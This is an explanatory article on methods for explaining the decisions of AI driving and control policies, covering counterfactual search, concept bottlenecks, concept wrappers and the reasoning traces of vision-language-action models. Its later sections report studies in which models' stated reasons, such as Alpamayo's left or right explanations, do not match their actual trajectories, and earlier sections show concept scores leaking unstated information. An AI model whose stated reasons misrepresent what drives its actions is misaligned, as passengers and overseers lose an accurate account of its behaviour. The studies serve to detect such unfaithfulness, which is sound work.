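- **Stochastic uncertainty** is how unreliably the actions lead to the new situation when chance also affects the outcome.

The slower approach to the lorry needs only a few actions, but it would score badly on fidelity if the policy never slows down on an open road. It would also be uncertain, because the lorry's driver might have pulled out at a different moment.

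*D'BEAST* (2026) looks for causes even further back, in the agent's training. It replays the training of a simulated driving agent with one recorded bad experience left out, then measures how much this changes the agent's preference for one action over another. The agent's observations at the moment of the decision stay the same, so the explanation is about what it learned from.

### Four methods on a bike-sharing system

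*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares three versions of RACCER with GANterfactual-RL. GANterfactual-RL trains an image-style generator to turn a situation where the agent takes one action into a situation where it takes another. The original RACCER explores a tree of possible actions. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that could lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind looks for different actions in the past.

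Gajcin and colleagues compared the methods on a policy that had learned to move bikes, not to drive. It moved up to ten bikes at a time between five simulated docking stations, using 38 features such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. They chose 100 situations in which the best action was much better than the worst, and for each one used each method to search for a situation in which the policy would have acted differently.

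| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 0.001 seconds | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

Each of the four methods found an answer in 99% of cases. They also scored nearly the same, between 0.55 and 0.57, on proximity, which measures how similar the new situation is to the original. GANterfactual-RL is fast only after more than half a day of training, which the others do not need.

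"Plausible" here means that no station held more bikes, lent out more bikes or had a larger shortage than its capacity allowed. The RACCER methods always meet this standard because they consider only situations the simulator can produce. Nearly one in five of the generator's answers described an impossible situation, which is a serious fault in an explanation.

Even the original RACCER changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, far more than most people would want in an explanation. The questions also specified no foil, so any different action counted. An explanation could therefore show when the policy would have moved seven bikes instead of six, even if the operator wanted to know why it had not used another station. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the explanations were useful to anyone.

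### When nobody can guarantee the smallest change

An accident investigator would accept a wait of 35 seconds, but most passengers would not. Faster computers and better software may shorten the wait, but for many models there is a mathematical obstacle to guaranteeing that the change found is the smallest.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results on how hard these explanations are to compute. Finding the closest counterfactual is tractable for a single decision tree and for a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. For ordinary neural networks and for combinations of many models, it is NP-hard, which means that no method can find the answer quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most experts think is false. Even for a perceptron, the search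 can become intractable if the changed input must also be plausible according to a neural network.

They also proved that accepting an approximate answer does not help for neural networks with a single hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs. No fast method can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best possible score on the objective of Wachter and colleagues, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The proof uses the logic puzzle of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions. The puzzle can be written as a small network that gives the desired output only for combinations that meet every condition, so a method that reliably came close to the best counterfactual would also solve the puzzle.

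These results are about the worst case, and a typical question may be much easier to answer. They also have little bearing on inputs that vary continuously, such as speed and distance. Artelt and colleagues note that methods without any guarantee often give useful answers, and suggest looking for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one.

Checking a counterfactual can be much easier than finding one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) shows that, for a model written as a known logical formula, the time needed to check that a given change flips the decision grows linearly with the number of inputs, but checking that no smaller change would flip it is intractable. A company can therefore show that its car would not have braked with a gap of 30 m by running the policy once on the changed input, but it should not call this the smallest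 such change without a proof.

### Properties that cannot all hold together

Amgoud and Cooper mainly study what we can demand of counterfactual explanations. They define nine desirable properties and identify seven combinations that no method can satisfy for every model and every decision. A simple constructed policy shows why:

| Traffic light | Road clear | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Stop | Stop |
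| Amber | Stop | Stop |
| Green | Go | Stop |

Suppose the car stops at a red light on a clear road, and a passenger asks why it did not go. We might want an explanation that identifies facts about the situation such that any change to those facts would have made the car go. "If the light had not been red" fails, because the light could have been amber and the car would still have stopped. Changing the road, or both the light and the road, does not guarantee that the car would have gone either, so no such explanation exists here.

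We might instead look for new facts that would make the car go wherever they occur. "If the light had been green" is not enough, because the car stops at a green light when a pedestrian is crossing. The car always goes "if the light had been green and the road clear", but the road was already clear, so this explanation includes a fact that didn't change. We also can't find a single explanation for every stop that uses only facts absent each time, because every condition in the table occurs in at least one stop.

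We can always provide a change that works in the case at hand, such as a green light on this clear road. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including the distance-based search of Wachter and colleagues, produce this least demanding kind of explanation. They think people would prefer the first kind when it exists, because one short statement covers every possible alternative, but they did not test this on people.

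A passenger can easily mistake an explanation of one case for a general rule. In the braking example, the car would not have braked at 15 m/s if the gap had been 30 m. At 20 m/s it would have braked with that same gap, because it would cover 30 m in only 1.5 seconds.

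## Explanations in human concepts

Gaps and speeds are easy to put into words, but a network that drives from camera images receives hundreds of thousands of brightness values, and a single value means nothing to a person. Suppose a passenger asks why the car braked and is told that it would have kept going if 3,000 pixels near the middle of the image had been slightly darker. Even if this is true, it doesn't tell the passenger whether the car braked for the pedestrian or the traffic light. Raw sensor readings cause the same problem. An operator who is told that a drone would have stayed level if one pressure reading had been 0.2% lower still doesn't know that the drone was landing.

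The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) criticizes methods that highlight the pixels with the most influence on an output, because people want to know whether the concept "human" mattered, or which of two concepts mattered more, and highlighted pixels don't show this. The realistic altered images in the previous section come closer to an answer, but the viewer still has to work out what changed and name it, whereas concept-based methods start with named concepts.

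### Finding a concept in a trained network

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues looked for concepts inside already trained networks. To find out whether the concept "children" affects a driving network's output, an engineer runs images with and without children through the network and records the numbers one layer produces. The engineer then trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets of numbers apart. The direction from "without children" to "with children" is the *concept activation vector*. Finally, the engineer checks whether a small step in that direction raises the network's score for slowing down.

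The engineer can choose the concept after training and needs only a set of examples. But the vector captures whatever separates the two sets of images. If all the pictures of children came from the town with painted markings outside its schools, the vector would partly represent the markings, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that the network responds to children.

### Putting concepts between the input and the action

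A *concept bottleneck* builds the concepts into the network, as Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of the network, g, turns the input x into a score for each of k concepts. The second part, f, turns those scores into the output ŷ and receives nothing else:

x → g(x) = (ĉ₁, …, ĉ_k) → f(g(x)) = ŷ

The second part is usually a weighted sum, so anyone can see how much each concept contributed. In this invented example, the car brakes if the total is above zero:

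| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution to braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 0.9 | 4 | +3.6 |
| Red light | 0.1 | 4 | +0.4 |
| Road clear | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | +3.4 |

If we set the score for "pedestrian crossing" to zero, the total falls to −0.2 and the car keeps going. If we set "red light" to zero instead, the total is still 3.0 and the car brakes. We can therefore tell the passenger that the car braked for the pedestrian and not for the light. Someone who sees that there is no pedestrian can also correct the score and get a new decision.

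Training needs the correct output y for each example, and a label c_j that records whether each concept is present. It minimises

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

L_Y penalises wrong outputs, L_C penalises wrong concept scores, and λ sets how much the concepts count. Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, which they described with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They chose λ = 1 for the X-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds.

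*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes two ways to train g and f separately. In *independent* training, f learns from the true concept labels. In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In both, g learns only to match the concept labels, whereas in joint training it can also adjust its scores to help f reach the right output.

### Seventeen explanations for a manoeuvre

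*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) applies a jointly trained bottleneck to driving videos. The model predicts what a human driver is about to do, such as turn left, change lane or stop. It receives a video of the road and a second video cropped to the area where the driver is looking. It groups similar features across the frames, then scores 17 explanations, such as "ego-vehicle is nearing the intersection" and "road is clear ahead on the left lane". It predicts one of seven manoeuvres from those scores.

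The bottleneck cost little accuracy. One version of the model predicted the manoeuvre correctly in 74.8% of cases without a bottleneck and in 73.2% with the full design. The explanations were much less accurate, and they depended heavily on λ:

| λ | Manoeuvre accuracy | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 71.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 74.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 28.3% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 30.0% |

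With λ at 0.1, the model predicted manoeuvres best, but its explanations were nearly always wrong. Seventeen numbers can evidently carry enough information to predict a manoeuvre without representing the concepts they are named after. A driver who read "road is clear ahead on the left lane" on a screen could not tell that the number beside it represented something else.

### When a score carries more than its name

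Researchers call this problem *leakage*. A concept score leaks if it contains information that is useful for the output but isn't part of the concept. In the braking example, the network could give "pedestrian crossing" a score of 0.90 when the car behind is close and 0.95 when it is far away. Both scores would correctly indicate a pedestrian, but f could use the difference to brake less hard when the car behind is close, and the explanation would not mention that car.

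Accurate scores are therefore no protection. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage by ranking the concepts from least to most related to the output. They train one simple classifier to predict the output from the true labels of the first ℓ concepts, and another to predict it from the network's scores for the same concepts. The least related concepts should be nearly useless for this, so if the scores do better than the true labels, they must contain something extra. With gap_ℓ as the difference in performance,

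LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

where Z scales the result so that it cannot exceed 1. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.10 on the bird photographs, 0.18 on computer-drawn shapes and 0.41 on photographs of celebrities. On the shapes, it leaked although its concept scores were almost perfect.

A score can also come from the wrong part of the image. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers masked the part of a picture that contained a concept, and the bottleneck still output certain values for it. It was presumably inferring the concept from its surroundings, much as the school car inferred a need to slow down from the marking.

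One suspected cause of leakage is that the list of concepts is too short. If the list omits "car close behind" and the correct action depends on it, joint training rewards the network for encoding that information in another concept's score. Some designs therefore add extra concepts that the network learns without labels, or a side channel that bypasses the concepts. Training then no longer favors leakage, but part of the decision depends on unnamed values, so the explanation is visibly incomplete.

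### Who labels the concepts?

Labeling with a longer list takes more work. For their driving model, Karuppasamy and colleagues had annotators watch 1,568 clips and choose explanations for each, and up to ten people voted on ambiguous cases. Some explanations remained very rare. "Nearing an intersection and traffic light is green" occurred with only two right turns, far too few to learn from.

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can do the labelling instead. Debole and colleagues compared such labels with those of human experts and found that the quality varied widely. On the birds, the best labeller was right 97% of the time when it reported a concept, and it found 90% of the concepts that were present. On the computer-drawn shapes, the best one scored only about 30% on both measures. Networks trained on such labels could still produce good outputs. One predicted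 the recorded gender of celebrities almost perfectly, although its concept scores were poor and its leakage was 0.92 out of 1. The labellers were small by today's standards, and Debole and colleagues expected that larger ones might do better. Better labels would still leave some leakage, since the bottlenecks trained on expert labels leaked too.

### Adding concepts to a car that already drives

A company with a working driving policy will be reluctant to retrain it from scratch around a list of concepts. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) therefore introduces the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which adds concepts to a policy after training.

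MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a module that researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional insert into the middle of a car's planning network. The module translates the network's intermediate numbers into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the final part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose a path. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled examples and also to reproduce the original planner's decisions, so that the car would drive as before.

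CW-Net then ran in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. The car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, but only because a separate emergency braking procedure took over. The planner was not properly configured to detect cyclists and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The driver assumed that the car's planner had detected the cyclist, but the concepts showed that it had not. The assumption was plausible, and a driver who made it might have waited too long to brake on another occasion.

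In larger online studies with driving scenes recorded in Las Vegas, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

The planner has to use the concept scores, but it may use them in ways their names do not suggest. For example, the score for "close to cyclist" could affect the steering when no cyclist is nearby. Ruling this out requires measuring how each concept score affects the output.

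### One vector for each concept

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measured this and designed a new wrapper to improve it, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network, or CCW-Net. Their main test is a simulated aircraft that follows another aircraft through a series of manoeuvres. A policy trained by trial and error controls the follower's pitch and roll. Four concepts from pilots' vocabulary describe what the follower is doing:

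- **Lead pursuit:** its nose points ahead of the other aircraft.
- **Lag pursuit:** its nose points behind the other aircraft.
- **Climb:** it is gaining altitude.
- **Dive:** it is losing altitude.

The follower is always in either lead or lag pursuit and always either climbing or diving, so exactly two concepts are present at any time.

CCW-Net leaves the original policy unchanged and reads the numbers in the policy's last hidden layer. An encoder turns them into one 16-number vector for each concept, M₁ to M₄. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present. Its direction can record how the concept appears, for instance whether a climb is steep or shallow, which a single score cannot do. A second component, h, combines the vectors into pitch and roll commands. The combining step has no constant terms, so a vector of length zero adds nothing of its own to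 the result.

### Necessity, sufficiency and independence

Rountree and colleagues first train the wrapper to imitate the original policy and recognise the concepts. They then add three penalties meant to make each concept account for its own share of the command. Let h(M) be the command from all four vectors, h(0) the command when every vector is zero, and Y the original policy's command. Let Δ_j be the change from h(0) when only concept j's vector is switched on.

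**Necessity** requires an absent concept to have no influence. A separate model generates M̃_j, a vector that concept j might have had in this situation if it had been present. Substituting it for M_j should leave the command unchanged, so training minimises

Σ_(j absent) ‖h(M with M̃_j) − h(M)‖²

**Sufficiency** requires the concepts that are present to produce the right command by themselves:

‖h(0) + Σ_(j present) Δ_j − Y‖²

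**Independence** requires the separate contributions to add up to the whole:

‖h(M) − h(0) − Σ_j Δ_j‖²

Suppose the follower is climbing in lead pursuit and the original policy's pitch command is 0.5. Let h(0) be 0, and let lead pursuit alone produce 0.1 and climb alone 0.4. Together they make 0.5, so the wrapper meets the sufficiency criterion. If all four vectors together also produce 0.5, and lag pursuit and dive contribute nothing, the wrapper meets the independence criterion. If the four vectors instead produced 0.6, the extra 0.1 would come from an interaction that belongs to no single concept. To meet the necessity criterion, the wrapper must keep the command at 0.5 when a vector typical of diving replaces the near-zero vector for "dive".

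An optional fourth penalty applies when a concept that is present contributes less than an equal share, to prevent one concept from contributing everything.

The "necessity" penalty trains the wrapper to ignore an absent concept even when someone switches it on. An operator who wants to know what the aircraft would do in a dive therefore has to replace "climb" with "dive" rather than switch on "dive" and leave "climb" as it is. This differs from the usual meaning of necessity, which is that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The usual meaning is a requirement on the concepts that are present.

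### How much of the effect passes through the right concepts

To test the result, Rountree and colleagues compare similar situations that differ in one concept, such as climbing in lead pursuit and diving in lead pursuit. They exchange the vectors between the two situations a few at a time and record how much the commands change. "Lag pursuit" is absent from both situations, so exchanging its vector should make no difference. They repeat this for every combination and calculate how much of the change each concept accounts for. The table shows these shares for a follower climbing in lead pursuit. The last row gives the average for all combinations.

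| Concept | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the penalties | CW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead pursuit (present) | 62.8% | 63.7% | 30.5% |
| Climb (present) | 32.0% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Lag pursuit (absent) | 4.6% | 9.5% | 41.0% |
| Dive (absent) | 0.6% | 1.8% | 17.8% |
| Present concepts, all combinations | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |

CW-Net recognised pursuit with 91% accuracy, and climbing and diving with 98%. But only half of the effect on the commands passed through concepts that were present, as we would expect if the effect were spread at random. If a pilot had read "lead pursuit, climb" on the display, the labels would have been correct but would have accounted for much less of the commands than they seemed to. This result comes from a simulated aircraft, so it does not show how CW-Net's concepts behaved in Motional's car.

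Most of the improvement came from the new architecture. The penalties added about six percentage points, and the margins of error with and without them barely overlap. When Rountree and colleagues added the penalties to CW-Net's architecture, the share of the effect that passed through the present concepts hardly changed, at 51.7%. They also tested iVAE, a general method for separating the factors behind a set of data. Its scores on a standard measure of separation were excellent, but its share was only 47.6%. It was a weak competitor because its concept accuracy was about 50%.

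In a simple car-racing game, sending more of the effect through the correct concept came with less accurate imitation of the original policy. The game's concepts are "straight", "left" and "right", and only one is present at a time. A version of CCW-Net with a single number per concept sent 89.8% of the effect through the correct concept, compared with 33.1% for CW-Net, but its error in imitating the original policy was about 28 times as large. Both could still complete the track. A version with 16 numbers per concept imitated the policy much better, but sent only about 75% of the effect through the correct concept.

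The measure is also better at detecting misuse of absent concepts than of present ones. When the follower goes from climbing to diving, the vector for "lead pursuit" may change the commands because pursuit works differently in a dive, or because the vector encodes information about the dive itself, which would be leakage. The measure counts both as a success, and a vector of 16 numbers can hold more hidden information than a single score.

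### Missing, meaningless and mislabelled concepts

Rountree and colleagues also varied the list of concepts and the quality of the labels. Most of these tests used a larger encoder, which normally sent 97.3% of the effect through the present concepts.

| Change in the aircraft test | Effect through present concepts |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| Labels for only 10% of the data | 93.3% |
| "Dive" removed | 94.6% |
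| "Lag pursuit" removed | 79.9% |
| 10% of labels wrong | 71.6% |
| Meaningless concept added | 61.1% |

The wrapper needs few labels, but they have to be right. When a tenth of them were wrong, the share fell by more than 25 points while the accuracy of the concept scores hardly changed, so checking only that accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

The meaningless concept is more worrying. It accounted for 36% of the effect with the larger encoder and 28% with the smaller one. Without the penalties, its share with the smaller encoder was 98%. The penalties help a great deal, but the wrapper still attributed much of the effect to a concept that should have had no role. On a real aircraft, somebody might well include an irrelevant concept by mistake.

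### What the causal claim covers

Rountree and colleagues limit their claim to the effect of the concept vectors on the wrapper's output. In Pearl's terms, they intervene on the vectors and leave the original policy and the outside world unchanged.

The original policy still has its own final layer, which the wrapper imitates imperfectly. In the aircraft test, the mean squared error was 0.125, or a typical error of about 0.35 in commands that range from −1 to 1. If the original policy flies the aircraft and the wrapper only supplies the explanation, the explanation describes an imitation, and Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies. If the wrapper flies the aircraft, the explanation describes the network in control, but the engineers have to show that the wrapper flies as well as the original policy.

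The claim also doesn't establish what the concept responds to in the world. Suppose engineers fit such a wrapper to the school car, with a concept called "children". In the town where it was trained, the encoder could respond to the road marking instead of to children and still agree with the labels about 99% of the time. "Children" might then account for the whole effect on the car's speed and meet all three criteria, yet the car would still drive past children on an unmarked road. To discover this, the engineers would have to change what is on the road, as in the closed-course experiment.

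### Concepts as an aid to human decisions

A bottleneck lets people inspect and correct the concepts, but this is useful only if they make better decisions as a result. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether they do in two studies with 705 participants. People judged whether emails were fraudulent in one study and which of two sparrow species a photograph showed in the other. Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of support, and the model classified eight of the ten correctly. The model used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds.

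| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of AI support were not statistically significant overall. People with access to the concepts did only slightly better than the model's own accuracy of 80%. The concepts did help when the model misclassified an email. People who saw them were then right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

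Users mostly changed the concepts that the model had got wrong. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. They were right on 88% of the birds when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone, though the people who used the feature may simply have been more careful. Changing concepts did not improve accuracy on the emails, perhaps because whether an email creates "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion.

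Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard for the user and the concepts are easy to recognise. Anyone can recognise "climb" and "dive", but "lead pursuit" is useful mainly to pilots. Participants in their study could examine each item before answering, whereas a safety driver who sees that "close to cyclist" is missing from a display has to decide at once whether to brake.

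## Driving models that state their reasons in words

A display based on a fixed list of concepts can show only what its designers thought to include. Some newer driving systems instead write sentences, using *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take in images and produce both text and a planned movement. Before outputting the movement, the model can write a *reasoning trace*, a text about the scene and the model's decision, such as "Slow down because the cyclist ahead is moving into our lane."

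Alpamayo, a family of openly available driving models from the chip company NVIDIA, generates written reasons for its driving decisions. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026 and released the weights of the latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August. The company presents the text as a causal explanation that makes driving decisions "inspectable and auditable". Developers run the models in data centres to train and check the smaller models that go into cars.

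### From images to a reason to a trajectory

NVIDIA's technical report on the first version, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), treats each drive as a sequence:

[camera images, recent motion, reason, trajectory]

The model generates the reason and the trajectory in that order, using everything that comes before each:

1. An encoder converts the images from several cameras into lists of numbers.
2. A language model reads these numbers and the car's recent motion, then writes the reason word by word.
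3. A second network, the *action expert*, reads the values that the language model stored while it processed the images, the motion and the reason. It starts from random accelerations and curvatures and refines them in ten steps.
4. An equation for how vehicles move converts the result into 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart. The positions are relative to where the car is now and the way it is facing.

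Alpamayo's action expert receives both the stated reason and the images, so it could plan the whole path from the images without using the reason. In a concept bottleneck, by contrast, information can reach the final decision only through the concepts.

Engineers could not simply close off this route, because a sentence like "Slow down for the cyclist" doesn't give enough information to steer a car. It leaves out where the lane goes and how far away the cyclist is. We can reasonably ask only that the sentence determine the decision, such as slowing or moving left, and that the images supply the details.

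### Where the reasons come from

NVIDIA calls the reason Alpamayo gives for a driving decision a "chain of causation", which is usually one sentence linking the decision to its causes. The developers found three faults in earlier datasets of driving explanations. Some explanations gave vague advice such as being cautious, some mentioned irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and some cited events that had not yet happened when the driver acted.

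In their own procedure, an annotator first watches the two seconds before a decision and notes anything that could matter, such as a red light or a stopped lorry. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and picks the driver's decisions from a fixed list, with at most one about speed and one about direction. The list distinguishes turns and lane changes from an "in-lane nudge", a temporary shift to one side within the lane. The annotator then writes a sentence that cites only causes noted in the first two seconds, preferring the most immediate one. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, the sentence should cite the other car. People checked about a tenth of the data, and vision-language models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest in a similar way.

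Annotators see what a human driver did and infer why, so each label is a hypothesis about the driver's reasons. A network trained on driving data paired with these labels can learn to drive well and write likely reasons without its driving depending on those reasons.

NVIDIA addressed this with a further round of training that rewarded good reasons, good trajectories, and consistency between the two. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that consistency improved by 37%, and that planning was up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than in a version that produced only trajectories. The gain in accuracy could come from what the network learned while practising explanations, so it is not evidence that the stated reason controls the car on a given trip.

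### Two claims about a stated reason

When a car slows and displays a sentence about a cyclist, a passenger is likely to believe that the trajectory depends on the text, so that a different sentence would have led to different driving. The passenger is also likely to believe that the text depends on the scene, so that the sentence would have changed if the cyclist had not been there.

Words can track a situation without affecting it, as when a radio commentator describes a football match. They can also affect what someone does without tracking the situation, as when a navigator directs a driver from an outdated map.

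In 2025, Song and colleagues questioned the first claim. They trained driving models with and without reasoning, images and information supplied as text. Planning stayed strong without the reasoning, and even without the images, but got worse without the supplied text. They proposed the *reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis*, that the reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan. Manalu and colleagues object that this evidence comes from comparing models that were trained differently. The comparison tests whether learning to reason improves planning, but not whether a trained model's trajectory depends on the sentence it has just written.

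### Editing the reason

To test that directly, Manalu and colleagues at KAIST let each of four models write its reason, replaced the text, and had the model produce a trajectory from the new text and the same images. They tested Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, as well as AutoVLA, which writes its path as a continuation of its text, and ORION, whose planner receives a numerical summary from the language model instead of the words. They used 799 scenes of real driving from DriveLM and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

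They measured changes by *average displacement error*, the mean distance in metres between matching points of two trajectories. Any new wording might disturb a network slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrase, original)

If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect is 0.6 m. For comparison, blanking the cameras moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 m, depending on the model. The table gives each effect as a share of that change.

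| Edit to the reason | AutoVLA, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | ORION, DriveLM | Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 19% | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Rewrite the decision | 8% | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision | 1% | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 1% | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |

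AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Averaged over both models, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an effect of 15.65%, compared with 3.26% for the three edits that changed the decision. A network that has always received text at that point may behave oddly without it, so the larger figure is not evidence that either model uses the meaning of its reasons.

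Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its stated reason changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but all three edits that changed the stated decision clearly changed the path. The model can apparently produce its usual path from the images and recent motion alone, but a sentence that contradicts that path can change it.

Whether 19% is a large effect depends on the decisions involved. Blanking the cameras hides the lane and all the traffic, so no sentence could be expected to matter as much. The effect of editing the sentence was 0.64 m. If one car keeps going at 10 m/s for 6.4 seconds while another brakes steadily from that speed to a stop, their paths are about 10.7 m apart on average. So if most of the edits turned "stop" into "go", 0.64 m would mean that the sentence had very little control. But a car that shifts half a metre to the left ends up at most a metre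 from one that shifts half a metre to the right, so 0.64 m would be a large effect for decisions like that. Separate results for each type of decision would settle the question.

A car should ignore some of these edits. If someone inserts "The path ahead is clear" while a pedestrian is in front of the car, it should still brake. But the more easily the images override the text, the less a passenger can learn from the text about why the car braked.

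Rewriting the decisions affected Alpamayo-R1, but the other two changes of meaning had almost no effect. The version that Manalu and colleagues tested was trained only on examples, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with rewards. The reward training may have strengthened the link between text and path, but NVIDIA lists different base language models for the two versions, and that difference may also matter.

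### Removing the object that the reason names

Manalu and colleagues tested whether a model's stated reason depends on the scene by erasing the object it had given as its reason. Five people rated samples from three editing tools, and the researchers used the highest-rated one, which scored 4.61 out of 5. It also removes shadows, reflections and glare that could reveal the object. They erased 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, and each model then produced a new reason and trajectory.

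None of the new reasons treated the missing object as still present. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly low standard. If the school car wrote "Slow down for the children", it could stop mentioning the children once someone erased them and still slow down because of the road marking. To find out whether an object was the reason, we also have to check whether the driving changes when the object is erased.

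Sometimes the model's path did not change as the new text implied. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspection and did not report how common they were.

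### Left, right and the bend in the road

They also checked whether unedited reasons matched the driving that followed. For every scene in which a model wrote that it would go left or right, they looked at which side its trajectory ended on.

| Model and scenes | Ended on the stated side | Share | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
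| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | Not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

The direction stated in the Alpamayo models' text matched their paths about as often as a coin toss would have. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction provides almost no information about where these models go.

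Curves in the road could account for much of this. Alpamayo measures positions relative to the car's initial heading, and the study describes no correction for curves. At 10 m/s, a car covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 m, following the lane moves it sideways by about 64² / (2 × 500), or 4.1 m. If the car nudges half a metre to the right while the road bends left, it ends up 3.6 m to the left of its original heading. This is counted as a contradiction even though the car did what it had stated.

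Nudges are also temporary, so a car that moves around a parked van and returns to the middle of its lane may show no shift by the last position. Both Alpamayo failures illustrated in the paper involve nudges. By contrast, a gap of about 7 m suggests that many of AutoVLA's decisions on DriveLM were turns at junctions, which are far too large for a gentle bend to hide. AutoVLA also did well on PhysicalAI-AV, but it stated a direction in only 74 of those scenes, which may have been the clearer cases.

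The figure of 71 in 155 is therefore weak evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 misdescribes its own driving. A fairer count would be based on the car's largest shift from the centre of its lane.

AutoVLA's text matched its path in about nine scenes out of ten, but changing the text hardly changed the path. The model also receives driving instructions, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the text and the turn. A passenger could use the text to predict which way the car will go, but would be wrong to think the car turned because of it.

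### Questions about what matters in a scene

Erasing an object tests a reason that the model has already given. A broader test is whether a model can tell which of the things it sees affect driving at all. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, a benchmark for driving models, sort visible objects into three kinds. In their example, a car drives through a junction with a green light above, a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the right:

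- The green light is *active*. Without it over the previous two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or direction would have been different.
- The pedestrian is *dormant*. She does not affect the car now, but could do so within half a second by stepping into the road.
- The parked car is a *distractor*. It is visible but has no realistic way of affecting the car.

A language model drafted a diagram of causes for each scene, and people then corrected it. They changed 46% of the 3,189 diagrams, mostly because the language model had listed a distractor as a cause. The diagrams led to 7,285 questions about 850 scenes, each either yes-or-no or multiple-choice with four options. A later check of 365 questions found errors in 0.82% of them.

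Random guessing would score 45.8%. The best of the 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%. Four models scored below chance, including Alpamayo-1.5 with 36.9%. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, which can push a score below chance. But Alpamayo-1.5 was also especially weak on questions about whether a distractor was irrelevant even though it was present while the car acted. It answered 17% of these correctly, compared with 70% for Cosmos-Reason-2.

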